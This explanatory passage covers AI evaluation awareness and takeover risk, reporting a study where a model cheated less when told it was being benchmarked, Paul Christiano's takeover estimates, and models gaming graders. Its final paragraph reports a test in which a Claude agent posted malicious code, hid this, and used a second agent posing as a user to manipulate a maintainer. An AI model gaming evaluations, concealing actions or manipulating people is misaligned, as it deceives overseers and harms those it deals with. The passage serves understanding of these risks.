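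In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in one test environment. The rate was 34%, but it fell to 7% when a line added to the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls these findings, which come from a couple of days' work, very tentative. If they hold more widely, a low rate of cheating in a recognisable test would be weak evidence of how a new model behaves elsewhere.

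### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped develop amplification, debate and training from human comparisons, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he considers the odds "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

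Part of the concern is that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading, as Field puts it. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says systems already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator appears to be looking for. The o3 experiment and the July attack support this part of the warning, but they don't establish the three-year estimate, which also depends on how quickly AI improves and how governments respond.

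According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for faulty rewards to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

One of his examples in Toronto also shows that a model can have a reason to predict and manipulate people even if a program alone decides its score. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent had posted malicious code to complete a task, but the software's maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid what it had done and used a second agent, posing as an ordinary user, to persuade the maintainer that its request was reasonable.
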